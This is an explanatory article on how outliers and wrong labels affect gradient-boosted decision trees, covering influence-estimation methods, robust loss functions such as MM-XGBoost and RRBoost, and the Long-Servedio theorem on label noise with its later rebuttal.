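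Even a correct record can use up splits that would otherwise separate the other records. Adding the flat of 200 square metres with a rent of €3,000 to the original six raises the average rent to €1,286, and the new flat has by far the largest error. The first tree separates it from the others, with a gain of 94.5, compared with 69.5 for the cut at 60 square metres. That split helps predict the rents of large flats but doesn't distinguish flats of 40 square metres from flats of 80. This probably helps explain why, in the simulations by Aragón Mladosich and Croux, leverage points that followed the true relation still increased XGBoost's error on ordinary test records.

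Trees use only the order of each input's values, which protects them against an extreme input value but not against a record in the wrong place in that order or one with an extreme outcome. Ju and Salibián-Barrera point out that outliers need not be extreme, since they may follow a different relation from the other records. For example, the flat mistyped as 300 square metres had an ordinary rent.

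### Measuring the influence of one record

In real data, nobody knows in advance which records are bad, but leave-one-out retraining can directly measure how much each one affects a prediction. It removes a record, refits the model, and compares the loss on that prediction before and after. If the loss rises, the record was helping. Testing every record in a table of 10,000 requires fitting 10,000 new models.

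Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, looked for a shortcut. They noted that deleting a record affects a tree in two ways. The leaf values change smoothly, while the cuts either stay the same or change abruptly. Their LeafRefit method keeps all the cuts and recalculates only the leaf values. A related method, LeafInfluence, calculates how the predictions respond to a tiny change in a record's weight. For a single leaf, with the earlier predictions held fixed, the response of the leaf value w to the weight of record i is

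−(gᵢ + hᵢw) / (H + λ)

where gᵢ and hᵢ are the record's gradient and Hessian. Under squared loss, this is the error that the record would still have after a full step, divided by n + λ. In the leaf with the outlier and 19 zeros, the first leaf value is 47.6. The response is (1,000 − 47.6)/21 = 45.4 for the outlier and −2.3 for each zero, so the outlier has about 20 times as much influence as any of its neighbours.

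The full calculation is much longer because each round's changes carry into the next. Changing one record's weight alters the prediction for every record in its leaf. Those records then have different errors in the next round, when they may share leaves with other records and change their predictions too. After many rounds, the outlier can affect records that never shared a leaf with it.

Sharchilev and colleagues tested LeafRefit on census data, dividing the training records by whether deleting them changed any of the cuts. They scored how well its ranking of influential records matched the ranking from actual retraining, with 1 as a perfect match. LeafRefit scored 1.00 for records whose deletion left the cuts unchanged and 0.10 for the others, so its ranking is unreliable for records that affect the cuts.

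### Deletion and relabelling experiments

Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, compared eight ways of estimating a training record's influence, using 22 datasets and four boosting implementations (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and scikit-learn's). Their method, BoostIn, adds up a training record's estimated effect over all the trees in which it shares a leaf with the record being predicted. It ignores how changes in one round affect later rounds, and was more than 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence.

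In one set of tests, Brophy and colleagues chose a test record, ranked the training records by estimated influence on it, removed the top 0.1% to 2%, and retrained the model. If the ranking is good, removing those records should sharply raise the loss on the test record. LeafRefit performed best, followed by BoostIn and LeafInfluence, which were close to each other. LeafRefit also performed best when the researchers gave the top records a wrong outcome instead of removing them.

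They also ranked records by their influence on a whole group of test records and removed up to half of the training data. On average, removing the records that BoostIn chose raised the loss on other test records 2.2 times as much as removing random ones. Replacing the outcomes of influential records with random values also did more damage than doing so for random records. The harm from a given number of bad records therefore depends heavily on which records they are, and someone who corrupts data on purpose can choose them. For finding outcomes that were already wrong, however, checking the records with the largest losses worked about as well as BoostIn.

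Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of each single deletion exactly, but it was surprisingly bad at finding groups of influential records. Removing its top-ranked record had a larger effect than removing any other method's top record, but removing its top two had less effect, on average, than removing only the first. Brophy and colleagues attribute this to changes in the cuts. Each deletion alone produced a different set of trees, and the effects of two such changes can partly cancel. The methods that held the cuts fixed did better because they left out these erratic changes and gave higher ranks to records that often shared leaves with the test record.

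### How often one record changes a cut

Lin and colleagues added or deleted training records and checked whether the best split at each node was still the best. It usually was when they changed a single record. When they changed between 0.1% and 1% of the data, the previous best split typically fell to second place, and the second-best split often has nearly the same gain as the best.

The two findings are compatible because a boosted model contains many cuts. The default model of Lin and colleagues has 100 trees with 20 leaves each, or 1,900 cuts. If deleting a record had a 0.1% chance of changing each cut, independently of the others, the chance of changing at least one would still be 85%. A change in an early tree then alters the errors that all later trees are fitted to. The leave-one-out result is also for the most influential record out of thousands, whereas Lin and colleagues describe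 what happens for most records.

They also give a rule for when a cut is safe. If a fraction r of the records changes, the best cut should stay best as long as its gain is more than 1/(1 − r) times that of any other. When one of six flats is deleted, the factor is 1.2. In the table with the mistyped rent, the best cut has more than 2.5 times the gain of the next, so it counts as safe. Yet deleting the flat with the mistyped rent moves the best cut from 45 to 60 square metres. This can happen when a record is extreme because the rule accounts only for how many records change.

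### Influential records that are correct

A record can have a large influence without being bad. Sharchilev and colleagues removed all but 17 of the 169 readmitted patients in their forties from a training set, then trained a model on the remaining data to predict hospital readmission. They estimated how deleting various training records would affect predictions for test patients in the same age group.

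Deleting one of the 17 records did more harm, on average, than deleting a record of any other kind. These patients were rare in the training data and were the model's only direct evidence about readmission at that age. An analyst who deleted the most influential records as suspected errors would have removed the most useful ones.

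## Loss functions that limit the influence of outliers

An analyst who cannot tell bad records from rare good ones can still limit how much any single record changes the model. Analysts usually do this by replacing squared loss with a loss whose gradient stops growing, or returns to zero, as the error grows.

### Five losses compared

Let r = y − F be a record's error. Ignoring the sign, the gradient is |r| under squared loss and 1 under absolute loss. Three other losses limit it as follows:

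- Huber loss: |r| up to a threshold b, and b for anything larger;
- Pseudo-Huber loss, a smooth version of Huber loss that comes with XGBoost: |r| / √(1 + (r/b)²), which approaches b;
- Tukey's bisquare loss: |r| × (1 − (r/c)²)² up to a cutoff c, and 0 for anything larger.

The table uses the constants from Aragón Mladosich and Croux's robust versions of XGBoost and gives errors in units of the ordinary noise.

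| Loss | Gradient, error of 1 | Gradient, error of 10 | Gradient, error of 100 | Hessian, error of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Absolute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Huber (b = 1.345) | 1 | 1.345 | 1.345 | 0 |
| Pseudo-Huber (b = 1) | 0.71 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Bisquare (c = 4.685) | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute, Huber and Pseudo-Huber loss cap the effect of an outlier, while bisquare loss removes it entirely once the error passes the cutoff. XGBoost divides by the sum of the Hessians (last column) when it computes a leaf value. Under all the alternatives to squared loss, a record with a large error adds almost nothing to that sum.

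### Friedman's absolute and Huber versions

Friedman included two robust versions in his original paper on gradient boosting. The version for absolute loss starts from the median outcome and fits each tree to the signs of the errors, +1 or −1. Each leaf's value is the median error of its records, so an outlier of 1,000 that shares a leaf with 19 zeros gets a leaf value of 0, where squared loss gave 47.6. If the outlier had a leaf to itself, the median would be its own error and the model would memorise it. But a split that isolates the outlier improves the fit to the signs very little, because the outlier's sign counts no more than any other record's.

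In each round, Friedman's Huber version of gradient boosting sets the threshold for large errors at the 90th percentile of the current absolute errors, so it treats the largest tenth as outliers.

He compared both versions against squared loss on 100 randomly generated relations between ten inputs and an outcome. Each dataset had 5,000 records for fitting and 2,500 for choosing the number of trees. He ran one test with normal noise and another with noise from the slash distribution, which produces many extreme values. The table shows how much each version's average error exceeded that of the best version for each relation.

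| Loss | Normal noise | Slash noise |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.2% | 364.6% |
| Absolute | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| Huber | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The 7.4% is how much worse absolute loss performed on clean data. Statisticians call this a loss of efficiency, meaning the method needs more records to reach the same accuracy. Huber loss avoided most of this loss, and Friedman recommended it. But his test put extreme values only in the outcomes, not in the inputs.

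### Estimating the scale of the errors

Huber and bisquare loss both use a threshold based on the size of an ordinary error. Estimating that size requires a model that already fits the good records well, but the analyst needs the loss to fit such a model. Ju and Salibián-Barrera point out that recomputing the threshold in every round doesn't solve this. Errors are large in the early rounds because the model has learned little, so the threshold is too high and outliers can be treated as ordinary records.

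Their method, SBoost, avoids a separate estimate by making the scale of the errors the quantity that boosting minimises. The scale σ is the number that solves

average of ρ(r/σ) = ½

where ρ is a bisquare loss rescaled so that its largest possible value is 1. One outlier can add at most 1 to the sum behind this average, however extreme it is. Take ten errors of size 1. With the constant they use, c = 1.547, the scale is 1.42. If one error becomes 1,000, the scale rises only to 1.53, while the root mean square rises from 1 to 316. With four errors of 1,000, the scale is still only 2.66. It breaks down when half the errors are bad.

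This robustness greatly reduces efficiency on clean data. With normally distributed errors, a cutoff of 1.547 sets the gradient to zero for about 12% of records and reduces it for many others. Ju and Salibián-Barrera therefore add a second stage and call the whole method RRBoost. The second stage starts from SBoost's predictions, keeps SBoost's final scale estimate fixed, and continues boosting with a bisquare loss whose cutoff is 4.685 times that scale. Only about three in a million normal errors are that large. In linear regression, this cutoff gives 95% efficiency, which means that matching the precision of least squares takes about 5% more clean records.

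They tested this in simulations with 100 runs per setting. The results below are average errors on clean test records for models fitted to 300 records with ten inputs each. The outliers' outcomes are too high by about 20 standard deviations of the noise.

| Training data | Squared | Friedman's Huber | Absolute | SBoost | RRBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.61 | 1.01 |
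| 10% outliers | 2.46 | 1.86 | 1.18 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| 20% outliers | 3.53 | 3.49 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 15.3 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 1.62 | 1.31 |

With 20% outliers, Friedman's Huber version was no better than squared loss. Its threshold, the 90th percentile of the errors, then falls among the outliers, so the loss barely limits their influence. An analyst could lower the percentile, but would need to know roughly how many outliers there are. SBoost was stable but inaccurate, and the second stage removed nearly all of the inaccuracy.

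In a harder setting, only five of 400 inputs affected the outcome. With 20% outliers, squared loss and Friedman's Huber version ranked fewer than 30% of the five among the most important inputs, while RRBoost ranked over 99% of them there. One would expect this if extreme errors determine where the trees split.

### Why a bounded loss needs a good start

Squared, absolute and Huber loss are convex, so their graphs have a single valley, and gradient descent moves towards the bottom from any starting prediction. Bisquare loss is flat beyond its cutoff, so its sum over the data can have several valleys, separated by flat regions where the gradient is zero.

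Suppose a table has 60 ordinary flats with rents of about €800 and 40 penthouses with rents of about €3,000, and one input is the floor. If the model starts from the median rent, about €800, its error on every penthouse is about €2,200. With a scale of €100, the cutoff is €469, so the penthouses all have zero gradient and separating them from the other flats gives no gain. The model keeps predicting €800 for penthouses however many rounds it runs, and treats 40% of the data as outliers.

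Ju and Salibián-Barrera found that starting from the median can fail in this way when outcomes vary widely. They start instead from a single small tree that minimises absolute loss. In the example, this tree would separate the penthouses with its first cut, and boosting would then start from small errors for both groups.

Uehara estimates curves with another solution, graduated non-convexity. The method starts with a scale ten times too large, where the loss is almost the same as squared loss, and reduces it in seven steps. By the time the loss starts to reject large errors, the curve already follows the overall trend. Uehara warns that the fit can settle on a cluster of outliers if the scale is too small at the start.

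### MM-XGBoost

Aragón Mladosich and Croux applied the two-stage idea to XGBoost in August 2026. XGBoost accepts any loss for which the user supplies the gradient and Hessian of each record, so they only had to derive these formulas and did not need to change the tree-building code. They tested four robust versions.

M-XGBoost computes the scale for its Huber loss once, as 1.48 times the median distance of the outcomes from their median. For the six flats, the scale is 1.48 × €300 = €444, which puts the threshold at €597. A rent wrong by €500 would therefore not count as an outlier, even though the correct rents lie within €60 of a straight line. The spread of the outcomes includes all the variation the model has yet to explain, so it can be a poor guide to the size of ordinary errors.

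Like SBoost, S-XGBoost minimises a robust scale of the errors. The scale depends on all the errors, so changing one prediction affects the loss of every record. XGBoost ignores these cross-effects and uses only each record's own second derivative. τ²-XGBoost uses a more efficient scale and still has a single stage.

MM-XGBoost has two stages:

1. It runs S-XGBoost for 50 rounds and computes a robust scale from the remaining errors.
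2. It holds that scale fixed, starts from the first stage's predictions, and runs another 50 rounds with bisquare loss and a cutoff of 4.685 times the scale.

The first stage should be no longer than the second, because the first finds the outliers and the second contributes most to accuracy. The method's accuracy was broadly similar to RRBoost's and often slightly better, and RRBoost took up to 100 times as long.

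### The 2026 simulations

Aragón Mladosich and Croux ran each simulation 100 times, with 700 training records and 300 clean test records. All models used stumps and a step size of 0.3, started from the median and ran for 100 rounds in total. The outcome was a known function of up to five inputs plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, so even a perfect model would have a root mean squared error of about 1.

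They contaminated 5% or 20% of the training records in one of three ways. For vertical outliers, they added a random shift to the outcome, usually moderate but occasionally enormous. For good leverage points, they moved the inputs, which ordinarily lie between 0 and 2, by about 10 on average and recomputed the outcome from the true function. For bad leverage points, they did the same and then added the random shift to the outcome.

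The first setting has a nonlinear function, ten correlated inputs and 5% contamination. The table gives the average root mean squared error on the test records.

| Method | Clean | Vertical outliers | Good leverage points | Bad leverage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 1.27 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 2.58 |
| Pseudo-Huber loss | 1.28 | 1.29 | 4.91 | 5.45 |
| M-XGBoost | 1.28 | 1.29 | 9.08 | 10.03 |
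| S-XGBoost | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| τ²-XGBoost | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| MM-XGBoost | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.29 |

The second setting is harder, with a different nonlinear function, 100 correlated inputs and 20% contamination.

| Method | Clean | Vertical outliers | Good leverage points | Bad leverage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 1.68 | 12.28 | 3.58 | 4.09 |
| Pseudo-Huber loss | 2.71 | 2.37 | 4.90 | 4.82 |
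| M-XGBoost | 1.71 | 2.18 | 3.50 | 3.44 |
| S-XGBoost | 3.61 | 3.57 | 2.78 | 2.77 |
| τ²-XGBoost | 2.34 | 2.60 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| MM-XGBoost | 1.86 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.88 |

MM-XGBoost had the lowest error under every kind of contamination in both settings. Squared loss's average of 12.28 is imprecise (standard error 5.85) because a few runs with enormous outliers dominate it. Half of the random shifts are smaller than 1, no larger than the ordinary noise. Only about one in sixteen is larger than 10, so a training set with 5% contamination has about two large vertical outliers.

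The same distribution puts most of the bad leverage points close to the true function. In the first setting, a leverage point typically has an outcome in the hundreds, and half of the bad ones are within 1 of the true function's value. This probably explains why the last two columns are so similar. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about leverage points that clearly depart from the true relation, such as the flat of 30 square metres recorded as 300.

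### Why Pseudo-Huber loss can do worse than squared loss

In the first table, Pseudo-Huber loss, XGBoost's built-in robust option, surprisingly had more than twice the error of squared loss on good leverage points (4.91 against 2.23). A second run of the same setting gave 5.02 against 2.43, so the difference was not due to chance. With ten inputs and 5% contamination, Pseudo-Huber loss also did worse on good leverage points in every other setting that used this function or a linear one. Results were mixed with the function from the second table.

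Aragón Mladosich and Croux report this sensitivity but do not explain why the robust loss does worse. One possible cause, inferred here from XGBoost's formulas, is its minimum leaf weight. By default, XGBoost rejects any cut that would create a leaf whose Hessians sum to less than 1. Under squared loss, every record has a Hessian of 1, so a single record can have its own leaf. Under Pseudo-Huber loss with b = 1, a record with an error of 100 has a Hessian of about 0.000001, which is too small for it to have its own leaf.

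Suppose 35 of 700 records (5%) are leverage points that lie beyond one end of an input's range, each with an error of 100. The model already predicts the ordinary records perfectly. Under squared loss, one cut separates the 35 points. Their leaf value is 3,500/36 = 97.2, and the ordinary records' leaf value is 0, so the ordinary predictions don't change.

Under Pseudo-Huber loss, the Hessians of the 35 points sum to only 0.000035, so XGBoost cannot put them in a leaf by themselves. The leaf has to include at least one ordinary record, whose Hessian is 1. The leaf value is then 35/(1 + 1) = 17.5, and with a step size of 0.3, the prediction for the ordinary record becomes wrong by 5.25. This error reduces the record's Hessian to 0.007, so the next tree has to include a second ordinary record in the leaf, and the errors spread inwards from the edge.

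This explanation fits several of the other results. Vertical outliers are scattered among ordinary records and their errors have both signs, so they rarely dominate a leaf. M-XGBoost, which had an even larger error in the first setting, uses Huber loss, which gives outliers a Hessian of exactly zero and caps their gradients at a higher value than Pseudo-Huber loss does. S-XGBoost and MM-XGBoost give distant outliers a gradient of zero, so these outliers do no harm to ordinary records in the same leaf. Repeating the simulations with the minimum leaf weight set to zero would test the explanation directly.

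LightGBM remained more vulnerable to outliers in the exploratory tests even with robust losses, so changing the loss may not be enough to protect it.

### Absolute loss in a causal-inference test

Uehara's experiments from May 2026 show how much the choice of loss function matters when a boosted model is one part of a larger analysis. They estimate how an outcome changes with the dose of a treatment. One model predicts the outcome from the other inputs, a second predicts the dose, and a final step relates their errors. Uehara's final step is already robust to outliers, so the remaining question is how the two prediction models handle them.

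The main tests used 800 simulated records, with outliers in 25% of the outcomes. Replacing boosted trees with Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on its coefficients, reduced the error of the estimated curve from 0.275 to 0.109. According to Uehara, a flexible model partly fits the outliers, which makes them harder to detect in the final step. A follow-up test kept the boosted trees and changed only their loss function.

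| First-stage model | No outliers | 25% outliers, spread evenly | 25% outliers, in one range of doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, squared loss | 0.103 | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| Boosted trees, absolute loss | 0.104 | 0.120 | 0.223 |
| Lasso | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.197 |

Replacing squared loss with absolute loss closed 97% of the gap between boosted trees and Lasso when the outliers were spread evenly, and 75% when they were concentrated. With 15% concentrated outliers, boosted trees with absolute loss did slightly better than Lasso (0.142 against 0.156, where lower is better). Most of the apparent weakness of boosted trees therefore came from squared loss. The evidence comes only from simulated data with five repetitions per setting, and the results are for the final curve, not the boosted model's own predictions.

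### What robust losses cost

On clean data, MM-XGBoost was almost as accurate as squared loss in the first setting, but its error was 11% higher in the second. Its error was 19% higher (1.90 against 1.60) with the second setting's function and ten independent inputs. Noise contributes about 1 to the squared error in both cases, so the model's own share was about two thirds higher. An analyst with clean data and a complicated relation between inputs and outcome would notice the difference.

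Robust losses also have more settings to choose, and a bad choice can stop the model from learning. XGBoost's default threshold for Pseudo-Huber loss is 1 in the outcome's units. Suppose 700 flats all start with an error of €300. If the table gives rents in hundreds of euros, each error is 3 and the Hessians sum to 22. If it gives rents in euros, they sum to 0.00003, far below the minimum leaf weight, and XGBoost cannot make any splits. With squared loss, changing the units rescales the predictions but leaves the splits unchanged.

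Outliers in the held-out records can also distort the choice of the number of trees. Ju and Salibián-Barrera therefore stop the first stage at the number of trees that minimizes a robust scale of the held-out errors, and the second at the number that minimizes a bisquare loss on those errors.

The model may discard rare but genuine cases, and this drawback is the hardest to detect. Suppose a bisquare model predicts €1,400 for the flat of 200 square metres, whose true rent is €3,000, and the scale is €100. The error of €1,600 is far beyond the cutoff, so the model learns nothing from its only evidence about large flats. This drawback can't be seen in MM-XGBoost's good results on leverage points, because the test records all had ordinary inputs. A method that learned from the good leverage points could have done better than MM-XGBoost on records with inputs of around 10.

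Sometimes the rare cases are the reason for building the model. If 95 of 100 insurance policies cost nothing in a year and five cost €20,000 each, the average cost is €1,000 and the median is 0. If all 100 policies have the same inputs, absolute loss leads to a prediction of 0, and bisquare loss can do the same. An insurer that set its premiums this way would lose money even though the data were correct. For the same reason, symmetric robust losses cannot fully correct for errors that all go in one direction, which was one of Uehara's harder test cases.

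Uehara also applied the curve-fitting method to real data on 442 people with diabetes. The method gave very low weight to two people who had a high body-mass index and an unusually high score for disease progression. Both records may be correct, and a doctor would probably want a model to learn from them.

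## Whether label noise defeats boosting

A wrong class label, unlike a mistyped rent, has limited influence on the trees, because its gradient under logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size. Boosting still has a reputation for handling wrong labels badly, and people usually cite a theorem by Long and Servedio (2009) as evidence. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* proved that, for a large family of losses, flipping even a small share of labels at random can make a boosted classifier no better than a coin toss.

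The theorem was meant to explain a known weakness of AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm that minimises an exponential loss. For a record misclassified by a margin of 5, the gradient has magnitude e⁵ ≈ 148 under exponential loss and 0.99 under logistic loss. Many people therefore blamed the exponential loss, and several later algorithms replaced it with one that grows more slowly, but the theorem implies that this change is not enough.

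### What the theorem states

Code the outcome y as +1 or −1, and let the model predict the sign of a score F(x). The margin of a record is z = y × F(x), which is positive if the prediction is right and large if it is also confident. A convex potential is a loss φ(z) that meets these conditions:

- it is convex, never rises as the margin grows, and has a continuous derivative;
- it slopes downwards at z = 0 and approaches 0 as the margin grows without limit.

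Logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)) in this coding, and AdaBoost's exponential loss, e^(−z), both qualify. Squared loss, (1 − z)², does not, because it increases once the margin z exceeds 1.

The score is a weighted sum of weak classifiers from a fixed set, F = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ, where each weak classifier outputs a number between −1 and 1. In each round, the algorithm picks the weak classifier for which changing the weight reduces the total loss fastest, then sets that weight to the value that minimizes the loss. The noise flips each training label independently with probability η.

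For every convex potential and every noise rate between 0 and ½, there is a set of examples that some weighted sum of base classifiers classifies perfectly, but on which boosting with randomly flipped labels misclassifies half of the original examples. This holds whether boosting runs until it minimizes the loss or stops after any fixed number of rounds. If the analyst instead caps the total size of the weights in advance, the misclassified share can still be arbitrarily close to half, depending on the set of examples.

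### Four points that defeat logistic loss

The main construction uses only two weak classifiers and four points, two of them identical. All four points have the true label +1. The small coordinates are multiples of a number γ that depends on the loss and the noise rate. For logistic loss and 10% noise, γ = 0.01 works.

| Point | h₁ | h₂ | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin point | 1 | 0 | 1 |
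| Puller | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Penaliser | 0.01 | −0.01 | 2 |

Since h₁ is positive for every point, h₁ alone with any positive weight classifies all four correctly. With clean labels, boosting can keep increasing that weight and push the loss towards zero.

With 10% of labels flipped, a point with score F has an average loss of 0.9 × φ(F) + 0.1 × φ(−F). This is lowest at F = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, where the predicted probability is 90%. To minimize the loss at every point, the model would have to give each one a score of 2.2, but it has only two weights to set.

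A weight of 2.2 on h₁ is right for the large-margin point but gives the other three a score of only 0.022, barely better than undecided. A weight of 220 would be right for those three, but the large-margin point would then also score 220, and each of its flipped copies would have a loss of 220. The weight on h₁ therefore stays close to 2.2.

That leaves h₂ to improve the other three points. One unit of weight on h₂ raises the puller's score by 0.05 and lowers each penaliser's by 0.01. All three start with nearly the same score and so nearly the same gradient. The puller's gain therefore outweighs the two penalisers' combined losses by 5 to 2. The weight on h₂ rises until the puller's gradient has shrunk enough for the losses to balance the gain, and by then the penalisers' scores have fallen below zero.

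| Weights on h₁ and h₂ | Large-margin score | Puller score | Penaliser score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.34 and 0 | 2.34 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.594 |
| 220 and 0 | 220 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.74 |
| 2.32 and 18.8 (minimum) | 2.32 | 0.96 | −0.16 | 0.568 |

At the minimum loss, the model gives the penalisers a 46% chance of being positive, so it misclassifies two of the four points. The weights in the first row classify all four correctly but have a higher loss. Because the loss is convex, it grows at least in proportion to the size of a confident error, so minimising it favours several low-loss errors over a few high-loss ones.

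### Early stopping and a cap on the weights

In this example, stopping early would help. The first round chooses h₁ and reaches the weights in the first row, which classify everything correctly, and the errors appear only in the second round. To rule out early stopping as a remedy, Long and Servedio choose γ so that the two weights at the minimum are almost equal, then rotate the points around the origin until the minimum lies on one axis. The first round now chooses that axis and reaches the minimum immediately, so stopping after any round gives the same bad classifier.

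The counterexample for capped weights uses two other points, (2γ, −γ) and (−γ, 2γ), both labelled positive, with slightly more copies of the first. Equal weights classify both correctly. But if γ is tiny and the weights are capped, every score is so close to zero that the loss is nearly linear. Increasing the margin of a correctly classified point then lowers the loss about as much as the same increase for a misclassified one. The model therefore puts all its weight on h₁, which gives the more numerous point the higher score, and misclassifies the other.

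By the same formulas, this also happens with clean labels, and the flipped labels contribute little to it. The result shows that a cap chosen without looking at the data can be far too tight. Long and Servedio leave open whether a cap that adapts to the data could tolerate noise, but suspect it could not.

### From the theorem to XGBoost

To get from this theorem to the claim that wrong labels defeat boosted trees in practice, one needs several further premises:

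- the software minimises a convex potential;
- it gets to the minimum, or fails on the way as the theorem's algorithm does;
- real tables resemble the constructed ones;
- the model is too rigid to change one group's score without changing the others'.

XGBoost's usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes is logistic, so the premise about the loss is true.

The premise about the algorithm is true for long runs. XGBoost takes small, penalised steps instead of choosing the best weight in each round, and Long and Servedio do not claim that their theorem applies directly to algorithms with different step sizes. But in their example the minimum of the loss gives a bad classifier, so taking different steps towards it helps only if training stops before reaching it.

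It is harder to judge how closely the theorem's data resemble real data, because they are constructed for a given loss and noise rate. With logistic loss and 10% noise, the four points cause the failure only if γ is below about 0.057, so the large-margin point must lie at least 17 times as far out on h₁ as the others. Long and Servedio also built a less artificial version with 21 yes-or-no inputs and 4,000 records, in which a simple majority vote of the inputs gives every true label. They flipped 10% of the labels and ran 100 rounds of boosting on each of 100 datasets. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost and 30% for LogitBoost, which uses logistic loss, while the flipped labels alone would account for at most 10%.

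The premise about rigidity fails for most boosted trees.

### The reply: blame the linear model

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that hundreds of later papers drew the wrong lesson from the theorem by blaming the convex loss or the boosting procedure. Their boosting algorithm can build several kinds of model while minimising the same losses in the same way. On Long and Servedio's points, it fails when it builds a linear model but succeeds when it builds a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier. In their experiments, the trees reached the best possible prediction at every noise level tested. The linear models also failed with asymmetric losses, which treat the two classes differently.

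On the four points, a tree can cut at h₁ = 0.5 to separate the large-margin point from the rest, and at h₂ = 0.02 to separate the puller from the penalisers. In each of the three resulting leaves, 90% of the labels are positive, so the best leaf value is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. The tree classifies all four points correctly, with an average loss of 0.325, compared with 0.568 for the linear model. The large-margin point has no extra influence on the tree, because all records in a leaf get the same score, however far out they are.

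This example is arguably too easy because all four labels are positive. A constant prediction would also be right, and the linear model fails partly because it has no constant term. Adding the mirror image of each point, with the opposite label, removes this shortcut. A constant prediction is then right on only half the points, and the linear model fails exactly as before. A single cut at h₁ = 0 still gives scores of +2.2 and −2.2 on the correct sides.

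The two groups agree on the mathematics. Long and Servedio themselves wrote that a model free to choose any score could incur the same loss on every error, and that boosting had good theoretical guarantees when the weak classifiers were rich enough. They also pointed to boosting algorithms that tolerate random noise by building a branching program, which is like a decision tree except that its branches can merge again.

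A boosted model is still a weighted sum of trees, though, and with very small trees it can be as rigid as the theorem requires. On yes-or-no inputs, such as whether there is a balcony or a parking space, a sum of stumps (trees of depth one) is a linear model. An analyst who sets the tree depth to one on such data is therefore in the situation that Long and Servedio tested with their 21 inputs.

### What remains when data are finite

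Mansour and colleagues assume, as the theorem does, that training covers every possible input, with each label flipped in exactly the stated proportion. A real leaf holds a limited number of records, so most of their labels may be wrong by chance. The table gives the probability that the wrong class has the majority in a leaf whose records all truly belong to one class.

| Records in the leaf | 10% of labels flipped | 30% of labels flipped |
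|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 2.6% |

Random label flips do little harm in large leaves, but a leaf with a single record fits that record's label even if it is wrong. XGBoost's default minimum leaf weight prevents such small leaves by requiring at least four records when the predicted probabilities are 50% and twelve when they are 90%. But as with outliers in numerical outcomes, the overlapping leaves of many trees can still isolate a single record.

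In the table with 21 inputs, the 2,000 penalisers can take any of 97,020 patterns for each class, so almost every one has a unique pattern. A tree that gave each pattern its own leaf would memorise the labels, including the flipped ones, and learn nothing about new patterns. The model has to share information between records to average out the flipped labels, but sharing it too rigidly caused the failure in the theorem. Trees therefore avoid the guaranteed failure but can still overfit.

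### Random and class-dependent noise

The good result for trees also depends on the flips being equally likely in both classes. Mansour and colleagues give a formula for this case. If a share p of the records in a leaf is truly positive, the expected share of positive labels after flipping is

p̃ = η + (1 − 2η) × p

If p is above one half, so is p̃, and the leaf still predicts the right class. For example, suppose 60 of the 100 loans in a leaf defaulted (p = 0.6). If 30% of the labels in each class are flipped, 42 of the defaults keep their correct label and 12 of the other loans are mislabeled as defaults. The leaf then has 54 recorded defaults (p̃ = 0.54), which is still a majority.

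Suppose instead that clerks record 30% of the defaulted loans as repaid but never record a repaid loan as defaulted. The file then shows only 42 defaults, and the leaf predicts repayment. More data does not help, because the expected share of recorded defaults is below one half. With this noise, every leaf with a true default rate between 50% and 71% makes the wrong prediction.

Even symmetric noise distorts probabilities. If 4% of salaried borrowers default and 5% of all labels are flipped, the recorded default rate is 8.6%. The model may still rank borrowers correctly, but a lender who uses its probabilities to set interest rates would charge for more than twice the true risk. If the lender knows the noise rate, it can reverse the calculation to recover the 4%.

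Label noise affects early stopping in the same way, because the held-out records usually contain wrong labels too. With symmetric noise, the measured error is η + (1 − 2η) times the true error. At 10% noise, models with true errors of 10% and 15% have measured errors of 18% and 22%, so the better model still scores better and the held-out records remain a usable guide to when to stop. With the careless clerks, the wrong prediction for the leaf would score better on the held-out loans, since "repaid" matches 58% of the recorded labels but only 40% of the true ones.

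### When XGBoost learns the wrong labels

To measure how quickly this happens, Eisenbürger and colleagues trained XGBoost with its default depth and step size on a dataset of 13,611 beans from seven varieties, after changing 10% of the labels. Under symmetric noise, a changed label could become any of the other six varieties. Under what they call pair noise, all the changed labels for a given variety became the same other variety.

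Early in training, the model predicted the true variety for most of the mislabelled training beans, then gradually learned the wrong labels. Its predictions for these beans matched the true and the wrong label equally often after about 60 rounds with pair noise and about 95 with symmetric noise. With 30% noise, accuracy on correctly labelled test beans also fell much faster under pair noise.

This makes sense given the labels in a large leaf of one variety. At 30% noise, 70% of the labels are correct under both pair and symmetric noise. The most common wrong label makes up 30% under pair noise but only 5% under symmetric noise, so pair noise is much easier to mistake for a pattern.

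Eisenbürger and colleagues conclude that boosted trees have some natural robustness to label noise, particularly symmetric noise, and that early stopping preserves it. With 30% pair noise and early stopping, accuracy on the Adult census table was 85.9%, compared with about 76% for always guessing the more common class. However, Adult has only two classes, which makes pair noise and symmetric noise the same, so this result is not evidence about class-dependent noise.

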